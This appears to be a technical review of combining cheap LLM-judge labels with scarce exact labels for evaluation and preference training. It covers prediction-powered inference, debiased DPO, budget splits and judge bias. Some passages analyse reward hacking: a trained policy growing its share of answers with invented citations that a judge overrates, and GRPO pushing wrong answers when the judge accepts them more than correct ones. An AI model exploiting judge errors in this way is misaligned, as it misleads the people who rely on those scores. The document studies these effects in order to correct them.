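The measured savings are modest. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, applied the method to human votes between pairs of models. With GPT-4 as the judge, it saved 12.2% of the human labels on Chatbot Arena and 11.9% on MT-Bench, so 200 labels were as useful as about 228 without the judge. Skywork-8B, a small reward model, saved 8.3% on Chatbot Arena as released and 24.8% after they fine-tuned it on human votes about other models. They estimated λ from the same votes they used for the correction, which introduces some bias, but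 the bias was negligible in their tests.

Newer judges should do better than GPT-4, but noise in the human votes limits them. If two people agree 81% of the time, as in the study by Zheng and colleagues, the correlation between their labels in an even match is 0.62. Using a second person as the judge would therefore save only about 38% of the exact labels.

A developer can also predict the saving by estimating ρ² from a small pilot sample. Zhou and colleagues found that ρ² matched the actual reduction in variance almost perfectly. If the estimate is low, the developer should find a better judge before buying more labels from the current one.

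### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference (PPI), after a general version introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). PPI gives valid confidence intervals for averages, quantiles and regression coefficients without any assumptions about the model that supplies the predictions. The original method could produce wider intervals than the exact labels alone when the predictions were poor. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixed this by estimating the best λ from the data.

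*PPI++* also extends the correction from averages to any model fitted by minimizing a loss. The corrected loss is the loss on the exact labels, plus λ times the difference between the judge-label loss on the large set and on the small one. Its expected value equals the loss that unlimited exact labels would give. PPI can therefore be used for training as well as evaluation.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani et al., 2026) treats PPI as one case of debiased machine learning, a family of methods that use flexible predictions without carrying over their errors. The paper applies these methods to leaderboards, where a judge's errors pass into the scores if a developer puts its predicted preferences straight into a ranking formula. The correction removes these errors from several kinds of score, including average win rates and Bradley–Terry scores, and can handle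 ties.

If the developer fine-tunes the judge on the same exact labels that later correct it, some bias will remain after the correction. The judge will fit those labels better than new ones, so its measured errors will be too small. Setting aside some labels for fine-tuning prevents this but leaves fewer for the correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) avoids that loss by training several predictors and using each exact label to correct one that was not trained on it. This gave consistently more precise results than a single split.

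### Why a judge rarely replaces more than half the exact labels

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge grades 10 of the answers wrongly. The judge flags all ten wrong answers, but also ten correct ones. A flagged answer is then as likely to be right as wrong, so the flags are much less informative about the model's accuracy than the 90% agreement rate suggests. Here ρ² is 0.44, and each exact label is as informative as 1.8 exact labels without the judge. If the judge instead misses five wrong answers and flags five correct ones, that figure falls to 1.25.

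*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, with randomly sampled yes-or-no labels, no unbiased estimate has a lower variance than PPI with the best λ. It also proves that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the exact labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Such a judge can therefore save at most half of the exact labels, however many verdicts it gives. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three quarters.

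The limit matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge. It applies to tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. A judge can save more when checking is much easier than solving, when the developer has trained a specialized judge, or when the evaluated model is weak. The theorem also covers only unbiased estimates, so a developer whose judge has a bias well below the break-even can still do better with the judge's raw verdicts.

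For pairwise comparisons, the theorem uses the new policy's win rate in place of the model's accuracy. The judge in the 62% example agrees with the exact labels 83% of the time, well above the policy's win rate of 64.6%, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Even so, adding the judge's labels increases the effective number of exact labels by a factor of only 1.7.

Dorner and colleagues found the same pattern on real benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the best possible multiplier stayed below two except when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the multiplier came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the multiplier somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it then slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

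Uncorrected labels can produce a wrong ranking when the judge is weaker than the models it grades. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge's own answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, models that are strictly better than the judge are ranked in reverse order. These models differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where a correct answer is marked wrong.

### Debiased DPO

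Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same correction to training. Their debiased direct preference optimization (DDPO) starts from the ordinary DPO loss. For a pair of answers y₁ and y₂, the policy's margin is

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right]$$

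The loss ℓ(m, z) is −log σ(m) if the label favors y₁ and −log σ(−m) if it favors y₂. DDPO averages this loss over the N judge-labeled pairs, then subtracts an estimate of the judge's effect on it from the n pairs that have both labels:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(m_i,\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\left[\ell(m_j,\hat z_j) - \ell(m_j,z_j)\right]$$

The bracket is zero wherever the judge and the expert agree. Where the judge wrongly picks y₂, the bracket equals m, so the correction rewards the policy for raising the margin in favor of y₁. This reward keeps growing with the margin, whereas the ordinary DPO loss levels off, so a policy flexible enough to memorize the corrected pairs could lower the total loss without limit. Xia and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming rewards are bounded. In practice, a developer should watch for margins that keep growing on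 those pairs.

The weight w_j matters when the exact labels come from an older dataset, whose answers another model wrote. It is the probability of the two answers under the policy that wrote the judge-labeled pairs, divided by their probability under the policy that wrote the exactly labeled pairs. Answers that are common in the judge-labeled data but rare in the exactly labeled data therefore count for more. These weights can become extreme when answers are long. If each of 200 tokens is 2% more likely under the first policy than the second, the ratio is about 52 for one answer and about 2,750 for a pair of such answers.

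The theory bounds how far the trained policy's expected reward falls short of the best achievable. Up to a constant, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert\hat w - w\rVert\right)$$

Here v measures the flexibility of the policy class, ν is the rate at which the judge disagrees with the exact labels, and ε is a lower limit on the reference policy's probabilities and on the weights. The first term shrinks with more judge labels. The second depends on the number of exact labels and is smaller when the judge is more accurate, because there is less to correct. The third comes from errors in estimating the weights and is zero when the developer knows them.

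The bound shows how the error scales, but its numerical value is unrealistic. If each token in a 200-token answer has a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, so ε is no larger than that and the bound is enormous. The bound also overstates the judge's usefulness. At 17% disagreement, the second term is as small as it would be with six times as many exact labels and no factor of ν. Yet in the 62% example, the same correction with λ = 1 made 200 exact labels only as useful as about 274 would be without it. The variance of an exact label is at most 0.25, so the disagreement rate must be well below 0.25 for the correction to help much.

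### Results with flipped and model-written labels

Xia and colleagues started with datasets that had a target label for every pair. They flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a bad judge, then restored the target label for 20% of the pairs, so those pairs had both a judge label and a target label. They compared DDPO with ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and with DPO on all the exact labels. In another test, they used labels from a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, instead of random flips. These labels matched the target labels, which came from the larger Qwen3-30B, 62% of the time.

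| Task | Mixed labels | Debiased | All exact | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, small model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

The film-review figures are win rates against the starting model. The summary and dialogue figures come from the runs with the least random sampling. When sampling was more random, DDPO scored 63.9% on summaries and training on all exact labels scored 62.1%, so differences of a point or two are probably noise.

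DDPO clearly beat the uncorrected mixture when labels were flipped at random, but random flips mainly test tolerance to noise rather than to directional bias. The test with the small model is closer to real use, because a model's errors tend to follow features of the answers. The error rate was about the same in both tests, but DDPO closed a smaller share of the gap with the small model. There it had to learn a pattern of errors, which random flips don't have, from the fifth of the labels that were exact.

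The experiments also lack a policy trained on only the fifth of the labels that are exact. When estimating a win rate with λ = 1, adding labels from a judge that flips 40% of them makes 100 exact labels only as useful as 63 would be alone. Training a policy is a different problem, but without this comparison we can't tell how much of DDPO's success came from the judge's labels and how much from giving the exact ones more influence. The experiments don't test the reweighting either, because both sets of labels came from the same pool of pairs, where the correct weights are all one.

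The experiments often used language models in place of people. GPT-4o-mini supplied the "human" labels for film reviews. The summary and dialogue tests with random flips used real human labels, but GPT-4o-mini scored the results. In the test with the small judge, Qwen3-30B both supplied the target labels and scored the trained policies, so a higher win rate there means closer agreement with Qwen3-30B.

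*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar method for image generators. The method's advantage over training on uncorrected synthetic labels was largest when those labels were most misaligned with human preferences. Such labels do the most damage to uncorrected training, so this result doesn't imply that a worse judge is more useful.

### Estimating win probabilities directly

DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which can fail when preferences are nearly certain. If people always prefer one answer, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, and the KL penalty no longer keeps the new policy close to the reference policy. Identity preference optimization (IPO) avoids this by maximizing the probability that the new policy's answer is preferred to the reference policy's, minus the KL penalty. Xia and colleagues' other method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO),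 corrects a judge's estimate of that probability.

At each training step, DIPO samples one answer from the current policy and two from the reference policy for each prompt, and the judge compares them. It then estimates the judge's bias from the doubly labeled pairs. It weights each difference ẑ − z by how likely the current policy is to write one answer and the reference policy the other, relative to how likely the policy that wrote the labeled pair was to produce it. These weights change as the current policy changes. DIPO also needs the judge throughout training, while DDPO works on a fixed dataset.

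DIPO assumes that the ratios between the current or reference policy and the policy that wrote the labeled answers stay within fixed limits, rather than assuming a minimum probability for every possible answer. Under this assumption, an error in the estimated ratios does less harm because its main effect on the bound is multiplied by the judge's error. The product stays small if either error is small.

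Xia and colleagues prove that DIPO reaches the lowest possible variance in large samples, but only if the judge's preference probabilities converge to the human ones. A judge with a fixed bias doesn't meet this condition. The correction still estimates the right quantity, but the proof no longer shows that its variance is the lowest possible.

In the experiments, where a language model always supplied the exact labels, DIPO beat IPO trained on mixed labels in every comparison. On film reviews, DIPO's win rate was 87.4%, compared with 79.9% for IPO on mixed labels and 96.4% for IPO on all exact labels. But an uncorrected offline version of IPO beat DIPO in four of seven comparisons. DIPO+, which gives the exact labels extra weight, improved on DIPO in all seven. The control-variate formula predicts this improvement when the judge is poor. For example, if the judge flips 40% of labels and the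 two responses are evenly matched, the best λ is 0.2, while DIPO in effect uses 1.

### Variance-reduced preference optimization

A developer can also use a control variate without an outside judge. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), in which the approximate labels come from an auxiliary model trained on the same human comparisons. This model can be more flexible than Bradley–Terry. For example, it can allow cyclic preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

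VRPO starts with the ordinary loss on the human labels and subtracts the loss that the auxiliary model predicts for the same pairs. It then adds the predicted loss on new pairs sampled from the reference policy. If the reference policy matches the one that generated the labeled answers, the two predicted losses cancel on average, so the auxiliary model's errors add no bias. The new pairs reduce the error that comes from labeling one particular set of answers.

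Ye and colleagues trained VRPO on Anthropic's HH dialogues and had GPT models choose between its answers and those of other methods. VRPO won 78–81% of comparisons with DPO and 53–64% with Dr. DPO, the strongest of the other baselines. Its advantage was smaller on a set of Reddit summaries. They attribute this mainly to the reference policy, a public model that didn't match the policy that produced the labeled answers because it was trained on a filtered version of the data.

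According to the theory, VRPO can't help if the Bradley–Terry and reward models are both correct, because its large-sample variance is then the same as that of ordinary training. In that case, the fitted model already accounts for how preferences differ between pairs. The remaining error comes from chance in individual human choices, which no prediction based on the answers can reduce.

This argument also applies to DDPO. Suppose the Bradley–Terry and reward models are correct and the judge's verdict depends only on the prompt and the answers. Then, in large samples, DDPO can't be more precise than DPO trained on the exact labels alone. Judge labels help more in estimating a win rate, where much of the variance comes from which prompts the developer sampled. Real reward models are never exactly right, and small samples may behave differently, so gains in training are possible, but a developer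 should test for them by comparing DDPO with DPO trained on the exact labels alone.

### When the policy leaves the labeled region

All of these corrections assume that the doubly labeled pairs represent the answers to which the correction applies, which becomes less true as training changes the policy. Suppose a judge overrates answers with invented citations by one unit of reward, and the starting policy writes such an answer one time in a thousand. A set of 200 labeled pairs contains 400 answers, and the chance that none has an invented citation is 67%. In that case, the correction contains no information about this error. If all other rewards are equal, training at β = 0.1 then raises the share of answers with invented citations from 0.1% to about 96%.

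Reweighting helps only if at least one such answer has an exact label. DIPO would give that answer a weight of about 957 and every other answer a weight of about 0.04, so the estimated bias would depend almost entirely on one expert's verdict. DIPO clips extreme weights to limit variance. If the developer caps them at 10, the correction for this answer is about a hundredth of what it should be, and most of the bias returns. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that the true ratios never reach the cap.

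Reweighting can lose a lot of information even when every kind of answer appears in the sample. Suppose the new policy picks the highest-scoring of k answers from the old one. After reweighting, n exact labels on the old policy's answers give roughly as much information as n(2k − 1)/k² labels on the new policy's answers. So 200 labels are equivalent to about 88 when k = 4 and about 6 when k = 64.

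DDPO doesn't adjust its weights as the policy changes. It corrects the loss on the original pairs and relies on the fitted margins to generalize to new kinds of answers. If the judge has an error that appears only on those answers, the corrected loss can keep falling while the policy gets worse. Collecting exact labels on the current policy's answers brings the weights back to one, so a developer who plans to train far from the starting policy should keep part of the exact-label budget for later rounds.

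## Dividing the labelling budget and choosing what to label

Besides holding back some exact labels for later rounds, a developer has to decide how to split the budget between exact and judge labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured how the best split changes with the size of the budget. They assumed that an exact label costs $1 and a weak one 10 cents. The labels were yes-or-no judgments of correctness rather than preferences, and the weak ones came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small language model. At each budget, they tried different splits, fine-tuning Llama-3 8B first on the weak labels and then on exact labels for different examples.

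### Three budget regimes

On average over five tasks, weak labels alone worked best for budgets up to $64, a mixture of the two at about $256 to $512, and exact labels alone from $1,024. The next table gives the best results for three of the tasks. The last column is calculated from the prices.

| Budget | Accuracy | Weak share of labels | Weak share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
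| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

The 30% share at $1,025 and the boundary at $1,024 nearly agree, despite seeming to conflict, because those weak labels cost so little of the budget.

The regimes arise because weak labels stop being useful sooner than exact ones. A budget of $64 buys 640 weak labels or 64 exact ones, and 64 examples are too few for the model to learn the task. After a few thousand weak labels, the model has learned most of what it can from them, including some of their mistakes. Spending another dollar on one exact label then helps more than spending it on ten weak ones. With a thousand or more exact labels, the model can learn the task from those alone. This matches the break-even formula, in which weak labels must be less biased to be the better choice as the budget grows. But a developer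 who used that formula to choose one kind of label would miss that a mixture works better at intermediate budgets.

The dollar boundaries don't carry over to other models. On MMLU, 1,024 exact labels did not reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's knowledge, while 256 elicited most of the 70B version's knowledge. GPT-4o-mini did well with 16. Current models are much stronger, so they probably reach the exact-only regime at smaller budgets, provided the labels only have to elicit abilities the model already has. Teaching a model a company's unusual taste in legal drafting may take many more labels. The budgets also exclude the 8,000 exact labels that Mallen and Belrose used to train the weak labeler, which would have cost more than the largest budget in the table.

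Later work suggests that the training method matters too. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to label comparisons from HH-RLHF. The baseline was trained on 50,000 of the original labels, a hundred times as much annotation as the probe used. With IPO, human raters preferred the model trained on the probe's labels to the baseline, but the DPO version did worse than its baseline. The original HH-RLHF labels are noisy, so they are easier to beat than careful expert labels.

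Exact labels can also go into the judge's prompt as examples. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave each LLM judge up to eight labeled comparisons, retrieved from a trusted set to suit the pair being judged. Examples don't always help. In 2023, Lee and colleagues found that eight fixed examples lowered PaLM 2's agreement with people on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%, though two examples helped slightly on harmlessness.

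### Training on judge labels alone

Developers have also tried training without human preference labels. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on human labels and another on PaLM 2's labels for the same dataset, then used each to train a policy. Human evaluators compared each policy with the supervised model it started from. On summaries, they preferred the AI-feedback policy to the supervised model 71% of the time and the human-feedback policy 73% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between the two policies was statistically significant. On the harmlessness task, evaluators rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy and 64% for the supervised model.

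One reward model was trained on PaLM 2's labels and the other on the same number of human labels, so PaLM 2's lower price gave it no advantage. But the human labels were far from exact, since people agreed with one another on 73–77% of summary pairs. PaLM 2 agreed with the human labels on 78%, so it was about as reliable as a second person. Combining both kinds of label did no better than using human labels alone.

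Judge labels helped much less in a harder setting. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used small language models to supply both the demonstrations and the comparisons for a larger model. The tasks were math problems, database queries and safe instruction-following. After supervised fine-tuning on the flawed demonstrations, the larger model outperformed the small one that wrote them. Several further rounds of DPO on the small model's comparisons improved performance little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it.

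On the math task, DPO did help when the comparisons always favored the better answer, so unreliable comparisons were a large part of the problem. DPO over-optimized the unreliable comparisons when the KL penalty was weak. A penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the policy too close to its starting point to unlearn the errors it had copied from the demonstrations.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same kind of comparisons to repair the demonstrations. The developer splits the demonstrations in half and trains a model on each half. Each model then writes new answers for the half it has not seen, where it is less likely to repeat memorized mistakes. The judge compares each new answer with the old one, and the new answers that win replace the old ones, up to 15% of the dataset. The developer then retrains the original base model on the revised data and repeats the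 process.

Refinement beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. It improves the data as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. It needs the judge, because performance fell when the researchers replaced demonstrations without any comparisons. They also tested refinement with people, who had one or two minutes to write each answer and up to a minute for each comparison. Refinement improved steadily over two rounds, while DPO improved slowly or stalled, depending on β. Refinement can still suffer from systematic bias. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer would gradually fill the dataset with long answers.

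The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. The PaLM 2 judge was much larger than the policy it trained, and the summary policy started from human-written summaries. The later study used judges smaller than the policy and demonstrations full of errors. Judge size can't be the whole explanation, since Lee and colleagues also tested a judge the same size as the policy, and that policy still beat the starting model 68% of the time. The algorithms also differed, and Ye and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Training on judge labels alone is therefore most plausible when the judge handles the task well and the starting policy needs only moderate changes. If the demonstrations are poor, comparisons may help more when used to repair them.

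### Which comparisons should get exact labels

Expensive labels are usually most useful when spread across many prompts. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) reports that, with the total number of labels fixed, a search model ranked results better when the labels covered more queries with fewer labels each. The paper recommends adding more labels per query as well as more queries only when labels are cheap.

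A developer can also buy exact labels for the examples where the model's predictions are least certain. Mallen and Belrose tried this after the weak-label stage, choosing examples whose predicted probability was closest to one half. With a budget of $257, accuracy was 79%, compared with 77% for random selection, a difference within the margin of error. There was no gain at the other budgets. The method also interrupts training while experts label the chosen examples.

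*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports a far larger saving. Its algorithm updates a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and a reward model after every 64 comparisons, and uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare next. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched ordinary training on 200,000. Part of the saving came from comparing the current policy's answers instead of the original policy's. A separate reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, both simulated the human choices and scored the results, so the feedback had random noise but no bias relative to the target.

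Disagreement among judges is another possible guide to which examples to label. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), three LLM judges compared corrections of ungrammatical text. Where human annotators reached a consensus, the judges' verdict matched it in 77.4% of cases when the judges were unanimous and 57.9% when they were split. The sample had only 50 unanimous and 50 split pairs, and the difference could be due to chance.

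Sending only split cases to experts would leave the judges' unanimous mistakes uncorrected. A safer approach gives every comparison some known probability π of getting an exact label, with a higher probability where the judge is more likely to be wrong. The corrected win rate is then

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat z_i + \frac{a_i}{\pi_i}\,(z_i - \hat z_i)\right]$$

where a is 1 if the comparison gets an exact label and 0 otherwise. As in the multilevel estimator, dividing by the probability keeps the estimate unbiased. When exact labels are scarce, its variance is lowest if π is proportional to the square root of the judge's error rate on that kind of comparison.

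In the grammar study, the error rate was 22.6% on unanimous cases and 42.1% on split ones. At those rates, a split case should be about 1.4 times as likely as a unanimous one to get an exact label. If a fifth of the cases are split, this targeting saves only about 2% of the exact labels. It saves many more labels when disagreement is a much better sign of error. If a tenth of the cases are split, and the judge is wrong on 45% of those and 2% of the rest, the saving is about 40%.

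### Choosing comparisons when the judge is biased

Choosing which comparisons the *judge* labels carries a different risk, because the selection can expose a bias that used to cancel out. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, express this in a formula. Let X be the difference between two answers in some feature, such as length, and let δ be the judge's probability of preferring the first answer minus the human probability. On the calibration data, the part of the bias that affects the fitted reward is the average of δX, written b_ν. On the selected data it becomes

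$$b_\xi = b_\nu + \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(\omega - 1)\,\delta X\big]$$

where ω is how much more often a comparison appears in the selected data than in the calibration data.

Suppose people are indifferent to length, but a judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time on chat prompts and 40% of the time on coding prompts. With equal numbers of each, the errors cancel and the judge appears unbiased about length. If the developer selects 80% coding prompts because they look more informative, the judge will pick the longer answer only 44% of the time, and the reward model will learn to penalize length.

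Their method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), estimates the human reward and the judge's bias together. If θ holds the weights of the human reward, people prefer the first answer with probability σ(X·θ) and the judge does so with probability σ(X·θ + W·a). Here W describes the features to which the judge responds wrongly and a measures how strongly it does so. Before buying labels, the method calculates how much a set of comparisons would reveal about θ:

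$$I_{\text{eff}} = A - C\,D^{-1}C^{\top}$$

A is the information the labels would carry about the human reward if the developer already knew the bias. D is the labels' information about the bias, and C measures how much the two overlap. The formula therefore discounts any information that could equally reflect the judge's bias. With one reward feature and one bias feature, the judge's labels keep a fraction 1 − r² of their information about the reward, where r is the correlation between the two features in the selected comparisons, computed without subtracting their averages. This fraction is 19% at r = 0.9 and zero at r = 1, where only exact labels can separate quality from bias.

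The last step weights the remaining information by its effect on the policy. An error in the reward for length matters a great deal if the policy's likely answers vary in length, and hardly at all if they are all equally long. NAOD chooses the comparisons that minimize

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(G\,I_{\text{eff}}^{-1}\right)$$

where G measures how sensitive the trained policy is to each part of the reward. In this method the exact labels come from a separate random pool, and the selection applies only to the judge's labels. But the same formula implies that exact labels are most valuable for features that strongly affect the policy and that the judge's bias could imitate.

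#### Results on Chatbot Arena

Du and colleagues tested the method with 17 judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, using 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. They measured *proxy regret*, which is β times the KL divergence between the closed-form policies for the learned reward and for a reference reward fitted to separate human labels. It is a proxy because the reference reward is only an estimate of what people want and because the researchers didn't train a language model on either reward.

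| How the comparisons for the judge were chosen | Proxy regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| No judge labels, human labels only | 18.25 | 56.8% |
| Most uncertain comparisons | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Same design without the bias discount | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.3% |

NAOD's regret was 29.1% lower than that of the same design without the bias discount, and 18.9% lower than that of D-optimal design, a standard way to choose informative data. The advantage shrank with more judge labels. Accuracy in predicting human choices barely changed, so the practical benefit may be small. Sending the judge the most uncertain comparisons was much worse than choosing comparisons at random. If the model's uncertainty is used to allocate labels at all, the uncertain comparisons are better candidates for exact labels.

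The budgets also exclude the 8,575 comparisons, labelled by both humans and the judge, that the researchers used to learn the judge's bias. The reference reward came from the same human labels, so a developer who had them could just use that reward. The experiment compares selection rules fairly, but it doesn't show that NAOD saves exact labels for a developer who starts without human labels.

Learning the bias from too little data can reverse the gain. If n is the number of judge labels and m the number of earlier comparisons from which the developer learns W, the expected regret is approximately

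$$\frac{\Phi}{n} + \frac{C_P}{m}$$

Φ is the design's sampling error, and C_P measures how sensitive the design is to mistakes in W. NAOD has a lower Φ than the design without the discount but can have a higher C_P. In a simulation with 960 human and 960 judge labels, NAOD did worse than the design without the discount when NAOD learned the bias from 240 or 480 earlier comparisons. The two did about equally well with 960 earlier comparisons, and NAOD did better with 1,920. A simpler selection rule is therefore a better choice for a developer with only a few hundred doubly labeled comparisons.

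### Full labels against cheaper preferences

Sometimes the cheaper option is a less detailed human judgment. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, consider a moderator who has two AI estimates of how risky a post is. The moderator can investigate fully and determine the true risk, or quickly pick the closer estimate. A full label costs ρ times as much as a preference. If each item's label type is chosen at random, the best mixture includes some preferences whenever

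$$\rho > \frac{e_1 - e_3}{e_2 - e_3}$$

Whether preferences are worth buying depends on how much information a preference and a full label each add to the free AI estimates, relative to their prices. If a preference adds a quarter as much information as a full label, preferences are worth buying once a full label costs more than four times as much as a preference.

Preferences can't replace full labels entirely. Suppose one model overrates every post by 20 points and the other by 30. The moderator always prefers the first, and would do the same if the errors were 2 and 3 points, so we can't infer the size of the errors from the preferences. Dong and colleagues prove that when full labels contain information that preferences lack, the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the share of full labels approaches zero.

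Their method, preference-calibrated active learning (PCAL), can also choose for each item whether to buy a full label, a preference or nothing. It first learns from a fully labeled sample which items are most informative, then makes each choice at random with known probabilities and reweights the results. On a dataset of online requests rated for politeness, PCAL gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on full labels. PCAL estimates a statistical quantity and doesn't train a policy, and it assumes that the moderator always picks the closer estimate. A judge with a length bias would violate that assumption, so the price rule applies to careful but coarse judgments.

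### Experts of mixed reliability

A budget may also pay for several experts, some of whom are unreliable. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, study this with simulated experts who compare the movements of simulated robots. Their method fits one reward R for everyone and a trust value α for each expert k:

$$P(\text{expert } k \text{ prefers } A) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,[R(A) - R(B)]\big)$$

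α is positive for a reliable expert, near zero for one who answers at random, and negative for one who consistently prefers the worse movement, which reverses that expert's labels.

Random errors averaged out as the number of comparisons grew. With two reliable experts and three who labelled at random, a simulated walking robot performed poorly after 500 comparisons (an average score of 263) but well after 3,000 to 5,000. Replacing one of the random experts with a consistently wrong one raised the score at 500 comparisons to 533, because reversed labels are informative once the method flips them.

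The method can't make that correction when consistently wrong experts outnumber reliable ones. Reversing the sign of R and of every α leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels alone can't be used to determine which group is right, and the method in effect treats the majority as right. In tests without a robot, it found the correct direction in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one adversarial one, but in none of the 200 runs with one reliable expert and three adversarial ones.

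Few real judges are wrong about everything, but a panel of language models may well share a bias on one kind of comparison, and on those comparisons it acts like an adversarial majority. A single trust value for each judge can't correct this because the same judge may be right elsewhere, but some exact labels on that kind of comparison can. If the reward with the correct sign agrees with exact labels 80% of the time, the majority of eleven exact labels will identify that sign about 99% of the time. When the experts are people, a negative α may also reverse a legitimate minority preference, so a developer should look at what the dissenting expert values before flipping any labels.

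### An allocation procedure

A developer who has the earlier budget of $10,000 and pays $10 for an exact label and 5 cents for a judge label could proceed as follows. The amounts are a starting guess.

1. Spend $2,000 on exact labels for 200 random comparisons of the current policy's answers. Have the judge label them too, and keep them out of training.
2. Spend $1,000 on judge labels and $1,000 on exact labels, with at most one comparison per prompt. Fit three reward models that each use $1,000 worth of labels: all judge, all exact, and half the money on each. Train the mixed one on the judge labels first, or use a debiased loss.
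3. Test the three on the 200 reserved comparisons. A difference of less than about six points may be chance, in which case the mixture is a sensible default.
4. Spend $3,000 on the chosen mixture. Give every comparison some chance of an exact label, with a higher chance where judges disagree or where a known bias could pass for quality. Record the probabilities and use them to reweight the labels.
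5. Train the policy for a limited time, then spend the remaining $3,000 on exact labels for its new answers. Use a random part of them to measure the judge's error again, and repeat the comparison of mixtures if that error has changed.

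## How judge errors act during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the answers that the judge scores, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A wrong answer that the judge accepts will therefore appear more often in the next batch and earn reward again, a feedback loop that does not occur with a fixed dataset. Most research on this loop concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automated check, such as unit tests or an answer key, gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.

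### The J threshold

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives what GRPO does with such a judge. Let w be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly. The judge accepts correct answers at rate a_c and wrong ones at rate a_w, so Youden's index J is a_c − a_w and the overall acceptance rate is q = a_c − Jw.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which is σ_r = √(q(1 − q)) in a large group. The result is the answer's *advantage*. On average it equals Jw/σ_r for a correct answer and −J(1 − w)/σ_r for a wrong one, so the gap between them is J/σ_r. The log-odds of a wrong answer fall in proportion to this gap times w(1 − w), the factor that makes updates small when the policy nearly always answers the same way. Converting log-odds back into a probability brings in w(1 − w) a second time:

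$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma_r}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

J is the only quantity in the equation that can be negative, so its sign determines whether wrong answers become more or less common. Their share falls toward 0 when J is positive, stays constant when J is 0, and rises toward 1 when J is negative. Random errors affect only the speed of this change. At a given σ_r, halving J halves the speed. This effect is milder than in estimating a win rate, where the number of samples needed scales as 1/J², because the equation assumes unlimited samples at every step.

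Rad and colleagues tested the effect of judge errors by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They flipped the unit tests' verdicts at random, at different rates for correct and wrong programs, and averaged five runs per setting. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
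|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
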